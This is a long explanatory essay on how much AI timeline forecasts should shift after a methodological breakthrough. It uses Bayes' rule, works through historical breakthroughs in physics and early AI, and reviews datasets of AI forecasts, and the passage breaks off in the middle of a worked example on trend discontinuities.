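# How much should a methodological breakthrough shift expectations about AI timelines?

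## What does it mean to revise an AI timeline after a breakthrough?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a date is hard to interpret without the forecaster's definition. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to judge how urgently they need to prepare.

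Toby Ord recounts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year stretch. Five years of that drop came from time passing, and the other 40 came from forecasters moving the expected date earlier. When a new method suddenly works, a forecaster has to decide how large a change in the expected date it justifies.

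### Timelines are distributions

Nobody knows the year, so a careful AI timeline spreads probability over many years. Ord's example is a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, meaning he thought arrival by that date was as likely as not. The middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, but most people who hear the median stated as "four years" will think of something between three and five.

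Medians can also agree where forecasts do not. The research group Epoch AI collected two from 2022: Metaculus users had a median of 2039, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for estimating how much computing power advanced AI would need, had 2040. But Cotra reached 90% by 2077, and the Metaculus distribution only by 2193. (The definitions differed a little, and Epoch AI filled some gaps in its table by fitting curves.)

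People sometimes repeat a median forecast without the condition it rests on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. AGI there meant a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. On the same assumption, the experts gave 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, so the unconditional probabilities are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the point of even odds falls some years after 2050. Using an average date instead doesn't solve the problem because, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* notes, the average is undefined for anyone who thinks AGI might never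 come.

Confusing these numbers can distort the size of a revision. In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and others reported that Kokotajlo's team had pushed back its forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says these reports compared the team's old most likely year with the output of a new model run on median settings. It also concedes that the team had not shown its old medians prominently. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

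Revising an AI timeline means changing a whole probability distribution over arrival dates. A breakthrough might raise the chance of a very early arrival but barely move the median. Or it might lower the chance that AI never arrives, without much changing the probability of arrival in any year before 2040.

### What counts as a methodological breakthrough

A methodological breakthrough is a new way of building or training AI systems that makes possible what earlier methods could not do at a reasonable cost. Recognising one requires a few terms, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, explains in more detail. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units, and a training algorithm adjusts the connections' strengths when the network makes mistakes. Deep learning, which has dominated AI since about 2012, means training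 networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The transformer, used in most leading general-purpose models, is a network design with an "attention" mechanism that helps it focus on the most relevant parts of its input. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and the public has had such models since September 2024.

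A surprising result differs from a methodological breakthrough because it can come from an existing method. For example, people may be astonished when a larger model built with the same method passes an exam that the smaller one failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of the earlier gains came from making models larger and using more data and computing power in initial training. Since January 2025, more of the improvement has come from techniques that developers apply after initial training and from extra computing power when models are used.

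A surprising result from a known method is mostly evidence about how much that method can achieve. A new method provides this kind of evidence too, but it also bears on how readily researchers find new methods and whether an obstacle that seemed permanent really was. The line between the two is blurry. Reasoning models, for example, appeared when developers got reinforcement learning, which was already decades old, to work on large language models at an affordable price.

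### Bayes' rule, with one example

The rule for revising a probability goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British clergyman, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes this as the degree to which a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data". The rule is then:

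new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, close to what the expert panel's answers imply, starts with odds of 1 to 4. A breakthrough then occurs that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. The odds become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or about 43%. If the breakthrough were only 1.2 times as likely, the odds would become 1.2 to 4, or about 23%.

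A forecaster needs to ask how many times more likely the breakthrough was if AGI is near than if it is far, because the size of the update depends on that ratio and not on how impressive the breakthrough was. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gets the same 43% from a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. A test with rates of 60% and 20% would be equally strong evidence. By the same arithmetic, a method that hardly anyone expected (6% if AGI is near, 2% if it is far) should move a forecast no further than one that most people saw coming (90% and 30%). A method that was equally surprising on both views should not move the forecast at all.

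People are bad at judging how strongly an event supports a hypothesis, partly because they check whether it fits that hypothesis and forget to check the alternative. *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes by Orloff and Bloom (2022), gives an example. Two people have left blood at a crime scene, one trace of type O (60% of the local population) and one of type AB (1%). A suspect has type O. If the suspect was there with one stranger, the chance of finding these traces is the chance that the stranger is AB, or 1%. If two strangers were there, it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 1.2%. The likelihood ratio is 0.83, so the match is slight evidence against the suspect's having been there. For a suspect of type AB, the same traces give a ratio of 50. Similarly, a new AI method can match what people who expect AGI soon predicted, even though sceptics had good reason to expect it too.

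The rule also works for more than two outcomes, since each gets its own likelihood, so two people can reach the same 43% with quite different timelines. Suppose both start with 20% on AGI by 2040, 60% on 2041 to 2100, and 20% on after 2100 or never. One thinks the breakthrough was equally likely under the two later outcomes, while the other thinks it was less likely if AGI won't arrive this century than if it arrives between 2041 and 2100.

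| AGI arrives | Before | After, likelihoods in proportion 3 : 1 : 1 | After, likelihoods in proportion 3 : 1.2 : 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| 2041 to 2100 | 60% | 43% | 51% |
| Later or never | 20% | 14% | 6% |

The likelihoods are hard to estimate. A doctor can look up a test's error rates, and people who disagree about the patient can still agree on those rates. Forecasters have no sample of worlds in which AGI was near to compare with worlds in which it was far, so they have to judge how much more likely a breakthrough would be in one case than in the other. When they disagree about how much to revise a timeline, it is often because they have judged this likelihood ratio differently without stating their judgements.

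Forecasters can keep a revision in proportion by considering how often such breakthroughs happen anyway. Scott Alexander argues for this approach in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, using the possibility that COVID escaped from a laboratory. His example is a person evenly split between two theories, one giving a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic from a lab leak and the other 10%. Proof that COVID was such a leak should raise this person's estimate for the next decade only from about 21% to 27.5%. Likewise, a forecaster who already expected an important new AI method every few years learns rather little when one arrives on schedule. Alexander allows exceptions, including events so improbable under one's existing view that the view must be faulty.

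Another mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Likelihood ratios from several observations can be multiplied together only when the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Three such observations with a ratio of 3 each would move the 20% forecaster to 87%. But a new method usually produces records on many tests within months, and those records are mostly the same evidence, so a forecaster who multiplies in a ratio for each one will update far too much.

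### Good revisions and lucky ones

Over-updating means moving a forecast further than the evidence available at the time justified, and under-updating means moving it less than that evidence justified. Later events don't change whether a revision was justified. If the 20% forecaster had seen only the weak breakthrough, with its ratio of 1.2, and had jumped to 60%, that would have been over-updating even if AGI then arrived in 2035. A colleague who moved from 20% to 23% would have revised correctly, even though that forecast would have looked too low in hindsight.

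This makes track records harder to interpret than they seem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and for the most part only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. This is good evidence that the forecasts were wrong, but showing that the forecasters updated too little would also require knowing what they believed before a particular event and how much that event should have changed their beliefs. Because all these groups were watching the same 18 months, their shared error is weaker evidence of bad habits than many separate errors would be. A long run of revisions in one direction is stronger evidence, because well-made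 revisions should not be predictable in advance.

### Real, faster, nearer

To assign a likelihood ratio to a breakthrough, a forecaster has to judge whether it is real, whether it speeds up progress, and whether it brings the final goal nearer. People often treat a yes to one of these questions as a yes to the others.

Doubt about whether a breakthrough is real should reduce how much a forecast shifts, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a real breakthrough would appear in 30 of every 100 worlds where AGI is near and 10 of every 100 where it is far, and a false alarm would appear in another 10 of every 100 in both cases. Until someone checks, the apparent breakthrough is twice as likely if AGI is near (40 in 100 versus 20 in 100), so a forecaster who gave a 20% chance that AGI is near should move to 33%. The forecast should then rise to 43% if the breakthrough is confirmed, or return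 to 20% if it is a false alarm.

A method that works may still speed up progress less than people hope. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed a year in which developers had greatly expanded the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. AI had not reached a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, although there had been reasonable arguments that it would by then. The length of task that models could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and around 210 over the longer record. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps.

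Whether faster progress brings the goal nearer is the most contested of the three. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Although this was a measurement rather than a new method, it raised the same issue. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November 2026.

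Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this assumes the last stretch of progress will resemble what came before. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else, because that may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. Tadepalli is right here, since METR measured nothing that bears on this doubt. How far forecasters should move in response to METR's estimate depends on why their timelines were long. Someone who expected AI research itself to be slow has been badly surprised and should move a lot. For someone who expected fast research to run into a shortage of data elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is much closer to 1, though probably still above it, since reaching that obstacle sooner leaves more time to get past it.

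## How did observers react to earlier breakthroughs in science and in AI?

It is too early to say who is right about METR's estimate. Older breakthroughs happened decades ago, so we can compare what informed people concluded with the evidence they had and with what happened next. Three cases from physics and three from AI before deep learning show different ways such reactions can go wrong.

### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1942

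Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms hold far more energy than any chemical reaction releases. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms with a beam of protons in Ernest Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory. A British newspaper, quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, promised "limitless energy" and said mankind's electrical power might multiply 160 times.

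Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, tried to dampen such hopes in a speech on 11 September 1933. According to the Times report reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he accepted that a single proton could release more energy than it carried. But he said that the method would not yield energy on average, and that anyone who looked for a source of power in it "was talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in Nature, includes the same warning and predicts that the neutron, discovered only the year before, would prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

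The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he describes crossing a street and realising that some element might give off two neutrons each time it absorbed one. A large enough lump of it would then sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons. Szilard did not know of such an element. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. Other physicists showed little enthusiasm, and he could not raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one. In December 1938, after another candidate had failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the idea.

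About two weeks later, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published their discovery of fission, in which uranium breaks apart when it absorbs a neutron. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr reached New York with the news on 16 January 1939. Szilard hurriedly reinstated the patent and sent a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to warn Enrico Fermi about a possible chain reaction, which Fermi had also thought of. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When they asked what he meant, he said there was a remote possibility of one, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if you may die of it.

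On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn found the extra neutrons in a single afternoon. Bohr still did not expect an explosive soon when he sailed home that year, according to an account in The New York Review of Books. He had worked out that slow neutrons split mainly a rare form of uranium, less than 1% of the natural metal, which nobody knew how to separate in quantity. The press had fewer doubts, and in June 1939 Lyon, in *SOURCE OF POWER*, told readers that a pound of uranium might replace 20 million tons of coal. The true figure is nearer 1,300 tons, even for the rare form. Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the moonshine speech. In a 1944 letter to Winston Churchill, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Bohr wrote that the bomb project would have seemed "a fantastic dream" a few years earlier.

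Rutherford was right about proton beams. But he also made a much broader claim, which a footnote to Szilard's memoir quotes from a 1939 biography: that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. His main evidence for this was that nobody knew how to do it, which is weak evidence when the most promising tool is a year old. Suppose nuclear power was going to arrive within 20 years. Physicists in 1933 would probably still not have known the method, with a chance of, say, 80%. If nuclear power was further off, the chance would be perhaps 95%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.84, enough to lower a 20% forecast to about 17%. (The historian John Jenkin thinks that Rutherford did see a possible route through neutrons and played it down for fear of a terrible weapon. In that case the speech was never an honest forecast.)

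Szilard's critics had a better case. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, shows that the patent relied on bound clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and on a beryllium reaction that would absorb energy instead of releasing it. He concludes that dismissing the patent before 1939 was reasonable. That seems right about Szilard's design, but its flaws were no reason to rule out other designs.

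Fermi's 10% estimate is harder to judge, since things with a 10% chance do happen, but it still looks low. Heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons than medium-weight ones, so the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would have excess neutrons, and Szilard immediately inferred that they must emit some. But Szilard thought he and Fermi differed mostly over what to do. Both wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

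### Cold fusion, 1989

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion joins light nuclei, which repel each other so strongly that experimenters normally need temperatures of many millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, into an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than chemistry could explain.

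Fleischmann was an eminent electrochemist, and many people believed the claim. Within three weeks, Texas A&M University reported excess heat and Georgia Tech reported neutrons. Utah's legislature voted $5 million for research. Thousands of chemists applauded Pons at an American Chemical Society meeting on 12 April.

Georgia Tech withdrew its result within days because its neutron detector had been reacting to heat. On 1 May a Caltech team told physicists in Baltimore that it had found no fusion and explained how mistakes in measuring heat could have misled the Utah group. In November a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and advised against special funding.

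Readers of the first announcement already had strong reasons to doubt it. When deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, about half the reactions release a neutron. One watt of heat from this source would mean roughly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who worked beside the cell for long. Fleischmann and Pons reported watts of heat but millions of times fewer neutrons. It was therefore easier to believe that they had mismeasured the heat, which happens often, than that they had found both a new way to start fusion and a new way for it to proceed.

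The early confirmations deserved less weight than they got. Researchers who think they see an effect can announce it the same week, but those who see nothing need time to rule out a fault in their own version of the experiment. The first replications reported in newspapers will therefore tend to be positive even if the effect does not exist. It was still reasonable to check, because the experiment was cheap and the potential benefit enormous. Even someone who gave the claim a 1% chance could sensibly have spent a month testing it.

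### High-temperature superconductors, 1986 to 1987

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. By 1986 the record had stood for 13 years at 23 kelvin, about −250 °C. Cooling a material that far takes liquid helium, which is expensive. Many physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. Then Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory reported signs of it above 30 kelvin in a ceramic, a type of material few people had thought worth trying. Early in 1987 groups led by Paul Chu and Maw-Kuen Wu reached 93 kelvin with a related ceramic. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), counts this as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The new ceramic was also more practical, because liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin, could cool it enough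 to superconduct.

On 18 March 1987, about 2,000 physicists crowded into a session in New York on high-temperature superconductors that ran until after three in the morning. Newspapers and magazines wrote about levitating trains and power lines that lose no energy. In July, President Reagan addressed a federal conference on commercial uses of superconductors and announced a national initiative.

Laboratories around the world reproduced the result within weeks, and Bednorz and Müller received the Nobel Prize that year. Commercial products took much longer. The ceramics are brittle and therefore hard to make into wire. The boundaries between their crystal grains also impede current, and strong magnetic fields reduce it further. A cable made with these ceramics first carried power at transmission voltage in a commercial grid in 2008, over about 600 metres on Long Island. Hospital scanners are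 the largest market for superconductors, and most still use older alloys and liquid helium.

The physicists in New York had good reason to be excited. A theoretical limit that many of them believed in had just been broken, and anyone with a furnace could check the result. The forecasts of trains and power lines had much less support. Forecasters treated temperature as the only obstacle, but a useful wire must also bend, carry a heavy current and be affordable in kilometre lengths. The new superconductors were ceramics, which were already known to be brittle. It was not clear in March 1987 how hard the other problems would be, which was a reason to give a wide range of dates.

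### The perceptron, 1958

In the 1950s a few researchers were trying to build machines that learned from examples instead of following instructions written in advance. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed one called the perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. After a wrong output, a fixed rule adjusts the weights.

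In July 1958 the US Navy, which was funding the perceptron, showed reporters a simulation of it on an IBM 704 computer. After about 50 attempts, the simulation had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported the next day that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The first version was expected to take about a year and cost $100,000.

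Rosenblatt's team built it, and it learned to recognise simple shapes and letters. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what such machines cannot do. The simplest limitation can be proved in a few lines. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, has to answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t.

- Both inputs are 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0.
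- One input is 1 and the answer must be "yes", so a and b are each greater than t.
- Both inputs are 1 and the answer must be "no", so a + b is at most t.

But if a and b are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. No choice of weights works, so more training would not help.

A network with an extra layer can do this easily, but in 1969 no method for training one was well known. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless, although they said the question needed research. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a leading textbook's statement that funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing". In the 1980s researchers popularised a training method for networks with several layers, and deep learning grew out of that work.

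Learning to sort cards by which side the mark is on is good evidence that a machine can adjust its own connections, but hardly any evidence that it will walk or become conscious. A learning machine with no prospect of either would pass the same test, so the Navy's forecast went much too far. Funders made the opposite mistake in the 1970s, when they treated proofs about one simple design as if they applied to the whole approach.

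### The ten-year predictions of Simon and Newell, 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had better evidence. By 1957 they and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that used rules of thumb to search for proofs. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In a talk that year Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued.

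None of this had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and it could do almost nothing except play chess. Yet according to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers had thought that whoever understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior".

Observers could have seen the difficulty at the time. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means considering some 800,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means more than 600 billion. A method that works on short proofs can therefore fail completely on a problem only twice as deep. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had published a similar calculation for chess in 1950. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer,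 in which no single component had an easily described function. Four years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a long attack on the field's methods, which Muehlhauser finds largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

Other informed people doubted the optimistic predictions without having a theory of their own. At the 1961 panel where Shannon spoke, John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, listed things that computers did badly. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, called this account "almost completely false", and Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704 could do if properly programmed. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

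Muehlhauser thinks he might well have shared the optimism if he had studied the field for fewer than 15 hours, mostly with optimists. If he had spent more than 40 hours and made a serious attempt at a forecast, he thinks his view would have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's. He admits that he can't be sure, because he already knew what came next when he read Dreyfus. Still, a careful outsider in 1965 could have found good published reasons to expect a wait of more than ten years.

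### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation, 1980 to 1992

An expert system is a program that applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which its makers collect by interviewing specialists. R1, the first big commercial success, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

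Governments joined in. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. In response, American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain restored AI funding it had cut in the 1970s.

Many AI researchers were less impressed. Minsky and Roger Schank told Fortune magazine in 1984 that the new systems relied on programming techniques about 20 years old, which cheaper computers had made practical. That year a panel of senior researchers discussed how to prevent an "AI winter", a collapse in support after expectations had risen too high. The collapse came anyway. Large sets of rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their authors hadn't foreseen, and the market for specialised AI computers crashed in the late 1980s. Japan's project ended in 1992 after spending more than $400 million. It had built fast parallel computers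 for logical reasoning, but industry did not want them, and the government offered the software to anyone who wanted it.

Companies that bought R1 and similar systems for narrow jobs were often right to do so, because the savings were real and justified buying more systems for similar jobs. But those savings were weak evidence about intelligent computers in general. If Minsky and Schank were right, the systems used a known method that had become affordable. Both optimists and pessimists about human-level AI would have expected computers to get cheaper, so the likelihood ratio would have been close to 1.

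### Was the early hype as general as people say?

Muehlhauser examined whether this history shows, as many people conclude, that AI researchers always promise human-level machines too early and that we should discount their forecasts today. He read several histories of the field, tracked down original sources, and found that talk of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973. After that, most researchers had learned to be cautious, and the 1980s boom was mainly about useful, narrow programs. A collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

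If Muehlhauser is right, there has been one recorded episode of exaggerated hopes for human-level AI, and opinion was divided even then. In the earliest known survey, from 1972, about 27% of the British and American computer scientists surveyed, who worked in or near AI, expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Some of the best-known quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article also described a robot doing things far beyond its abilities and called Alan Turing "Ronald". However, Minsky did make an optimistic prediction in his own 1967 book, where he wrote that the problem would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

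Muehlhauser is less convincing about Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Muehlhauser thinks the context softens this forecast, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But Simon's technical forecast was as bold as the short quotation makes it sound. Even if machines could do every job, people might still do some of them because using machines elsewhere would be more profitable.

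### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of these forecasts. It uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two other researchers had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about the field.

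Researchers tested two jokes about AI predictions. The first is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The evidence didn't support this, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found some support for the second joke, that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 21 of 62 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that current forecasts looked just like the 15 that had already failed.

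Neither conclusion held up when checked. In 2016, AI Impacts pointed out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the public data had no column showing which forecasters were experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and noted that Katja Grace of AI Impacts could find it because the data were public. Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the dataset by the forecasters' fields.

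| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. People who worked on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists choose that work.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that every year for 30 years, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that it doesn't arrive in that time. Two thirds of the failed predictions will then be ten-year ones, one third will be twenty-year ones, and none will be thirty-year ones, because those have only begun to come due. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter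 timelines than the full set. If the timelines look the same, people must have changed how they predict, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

The cluster around 20 years has held up better, although it doesn't prove that forecasters were careless. Someone who believes that AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will put the median 20 years away this year and again next year, without making any mistake. The cluster does suggest that the typical forecast had little to do with events. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the correlation between the year of a prediction and the wait it implied was only 0.13. The earliest group is an exception. All six predictions from before 1980 implied waits shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

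These data cannot show how anyone reacted to a particular breakthrough, because most of the predictions date from after 2000 and few people appear often enough for us to track their revisions. The mathematician I. J. Good is a partial exception. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence around 1994, give or take ten years. The two targets differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable, but after 11 years of research his central estimate had moved about 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994. He was learning from slow progress, though his estimate was still much too early.

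### Four kinds of error

Believing a false result, as many people did with cold fusion, is the easiest error to correct. Other laboratories had strong reasons to check the claim and could do so within weeks, so a forecaster who had overreacted could correct the forecast by early summer. The practical lesson is to make a large revision only after independent groups have had time to report failures as well as successes.

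It takes much longer to discover that a successful method is narrow. The perceptron did learn and R1 did save money, so replicating those results would not have shown that the methods weren't general, and each new application could seem to confirm that they were. It would have helped to start with the tasks each method should fail at if it were narrow. Minsky and Papert did this for the perceptron, but not until 11 years after the press demonstration.

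Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate how long a discovery will take to become useful. The enthusiasts for superconductors expected products too soon because they considered one obstacle and overlooked several others. The delay also depends partly on how much people want to use the discovery. Bohr correctly identified the main obstacle to a bomb but expected too long a wait, because he didn't foresee how much the American government would spend to overcome it.

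Dismissing a possibility because nobody knows how to achieve it is the hardest forecasting error to correct. Rutherford made this error about nuclear power, and the funders who abandoned neural networks made a similar one. Under Bayes' rule, a lower starting probability takes stronger evidence to overcome. Fermi's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would have brought him to even odds, and a single afternoon's experiment could provide that. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would have needed a ratio of 999 to reach even odds, and no evidence would have been enough for someone who started at zero.

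These errors need different remedies, so becoming generally more sceptical or more open-minded won't fix them all. More scepticism would have helped with cold fusion but made Rutherford's mistake worse.

### Why famous cases mislead

Writers choose these stories because they are striking, and a story is most striking when somebody eminent turned out to be badly wrong. Suppose that physicists gave 100 strange ideas a 10% chance each, and ten of them worked. The physicists' estimates would have been accurate, but historians would write about the ten ideas that worked, and each of those estimates would look like a blunder. The other 90 ideas would be forgotten, as Szilard's hopes for beryllium would have been if he had not later been right about something else. For the same reason, hardly anyone records when a new method appeared and experts revised their views by a sensible amount.

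Retelling makes this worse. Rutherford's warning concerned a particular way of splitting atoms. Two days later, Evening Star's *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand, reported him as saying that experiments had proved all such hopes to be moonshine. Adams (2013), in *Anniversary*, writes that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, in 1942, but Szilard's own memoir describes failed searches for a suitable element and a water and uranium design that he and Fermi believed in until a visitor explained why it wouldn't work. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which retells the story for today's debate about AI, goes straight from Szilard's idea at the street corner to Fermi's "Nuts!" More than five years separated the two, and in that time fission was discovered, which changed what a reasonable person should have believed.

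The record of AI forecasts also has gaps. Most early AI papers contain no predicted dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write their views down. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. Its collection of 65 forecasts also draws on a narrow set of sources, with about 70% coming from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Widening the search to other fields may not help much. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score.

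Even careful studies often begin with famous examples. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions, including Dreyfus's attack on AI research and the proposal for the 1956 conference that launched the field. Case studies like these can show how a forecast goes wrong, but not how often observers overreact or underreact, because nobody counted the breakthroughs that people judged about right.

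## How often does a new method break the trend of progress?

Nobody has counted how often observers misjudge breakthroughs, but AI Impacts has counted how often new technology breaks a trend. It studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. Forecasters can use the results as a base rate, a starting estimate of how common sudden leaps are before they consider anything special about AI.

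### Jumps in 38 trends

The researchers began with inventions that might have caused sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one they chose a measure, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures. They then worked out how many years early each new figure arrived, given the earlier rate of progress. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800.

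- The gain is 800 − 600 = 200 units.
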